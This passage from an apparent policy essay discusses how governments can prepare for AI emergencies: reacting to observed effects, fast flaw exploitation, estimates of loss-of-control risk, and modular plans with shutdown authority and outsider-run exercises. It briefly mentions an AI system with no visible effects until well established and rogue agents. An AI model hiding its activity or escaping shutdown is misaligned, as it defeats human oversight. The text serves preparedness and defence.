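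Governments can partly get around this by responding to what they observe instead of to its cause. A portal with a security flaw should go offline no matter who found the flaw. Speed matters more than diagnosis here, because AI has greatly shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, put that time at about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Services Australia took more than three times as long to open its email. But responding to what they observe won't help governments stop an AI system that has no visible effects until it is well established.

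Experts also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst kind of loss of control should make it a national priority. In the example above, a 5% chance would justify halting a model but not cutting the power. While the disagreement continues, a government can take the steps that would be worth taking even on a sceptic's estimate, such as staffing a telephone, and collect evidence on the rest. But these steps do least about the dangers that worry people most, and a government might stop once it has finished them.

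A detailed plan can also fit the wrong scenario, as Britain's influenza plans and the World Bank's pandemic insurance did. AI changes quickly, so a plan written around the models of 2026 could be out of date before anybody has practised it. Chatham House recommends agreements made of separate parts that governments can combine to suit the crisis, and the same approach works for a national plan. Phone numbers, the names of people who can order a shutdown, and draft legal powers are useful in almost any AI emergency, whereas a script for one kind of rogue agent is not. To test a plan against surprises, a government could have outsiders write the next exercise and keep the scenario from the people who wrote the plan.
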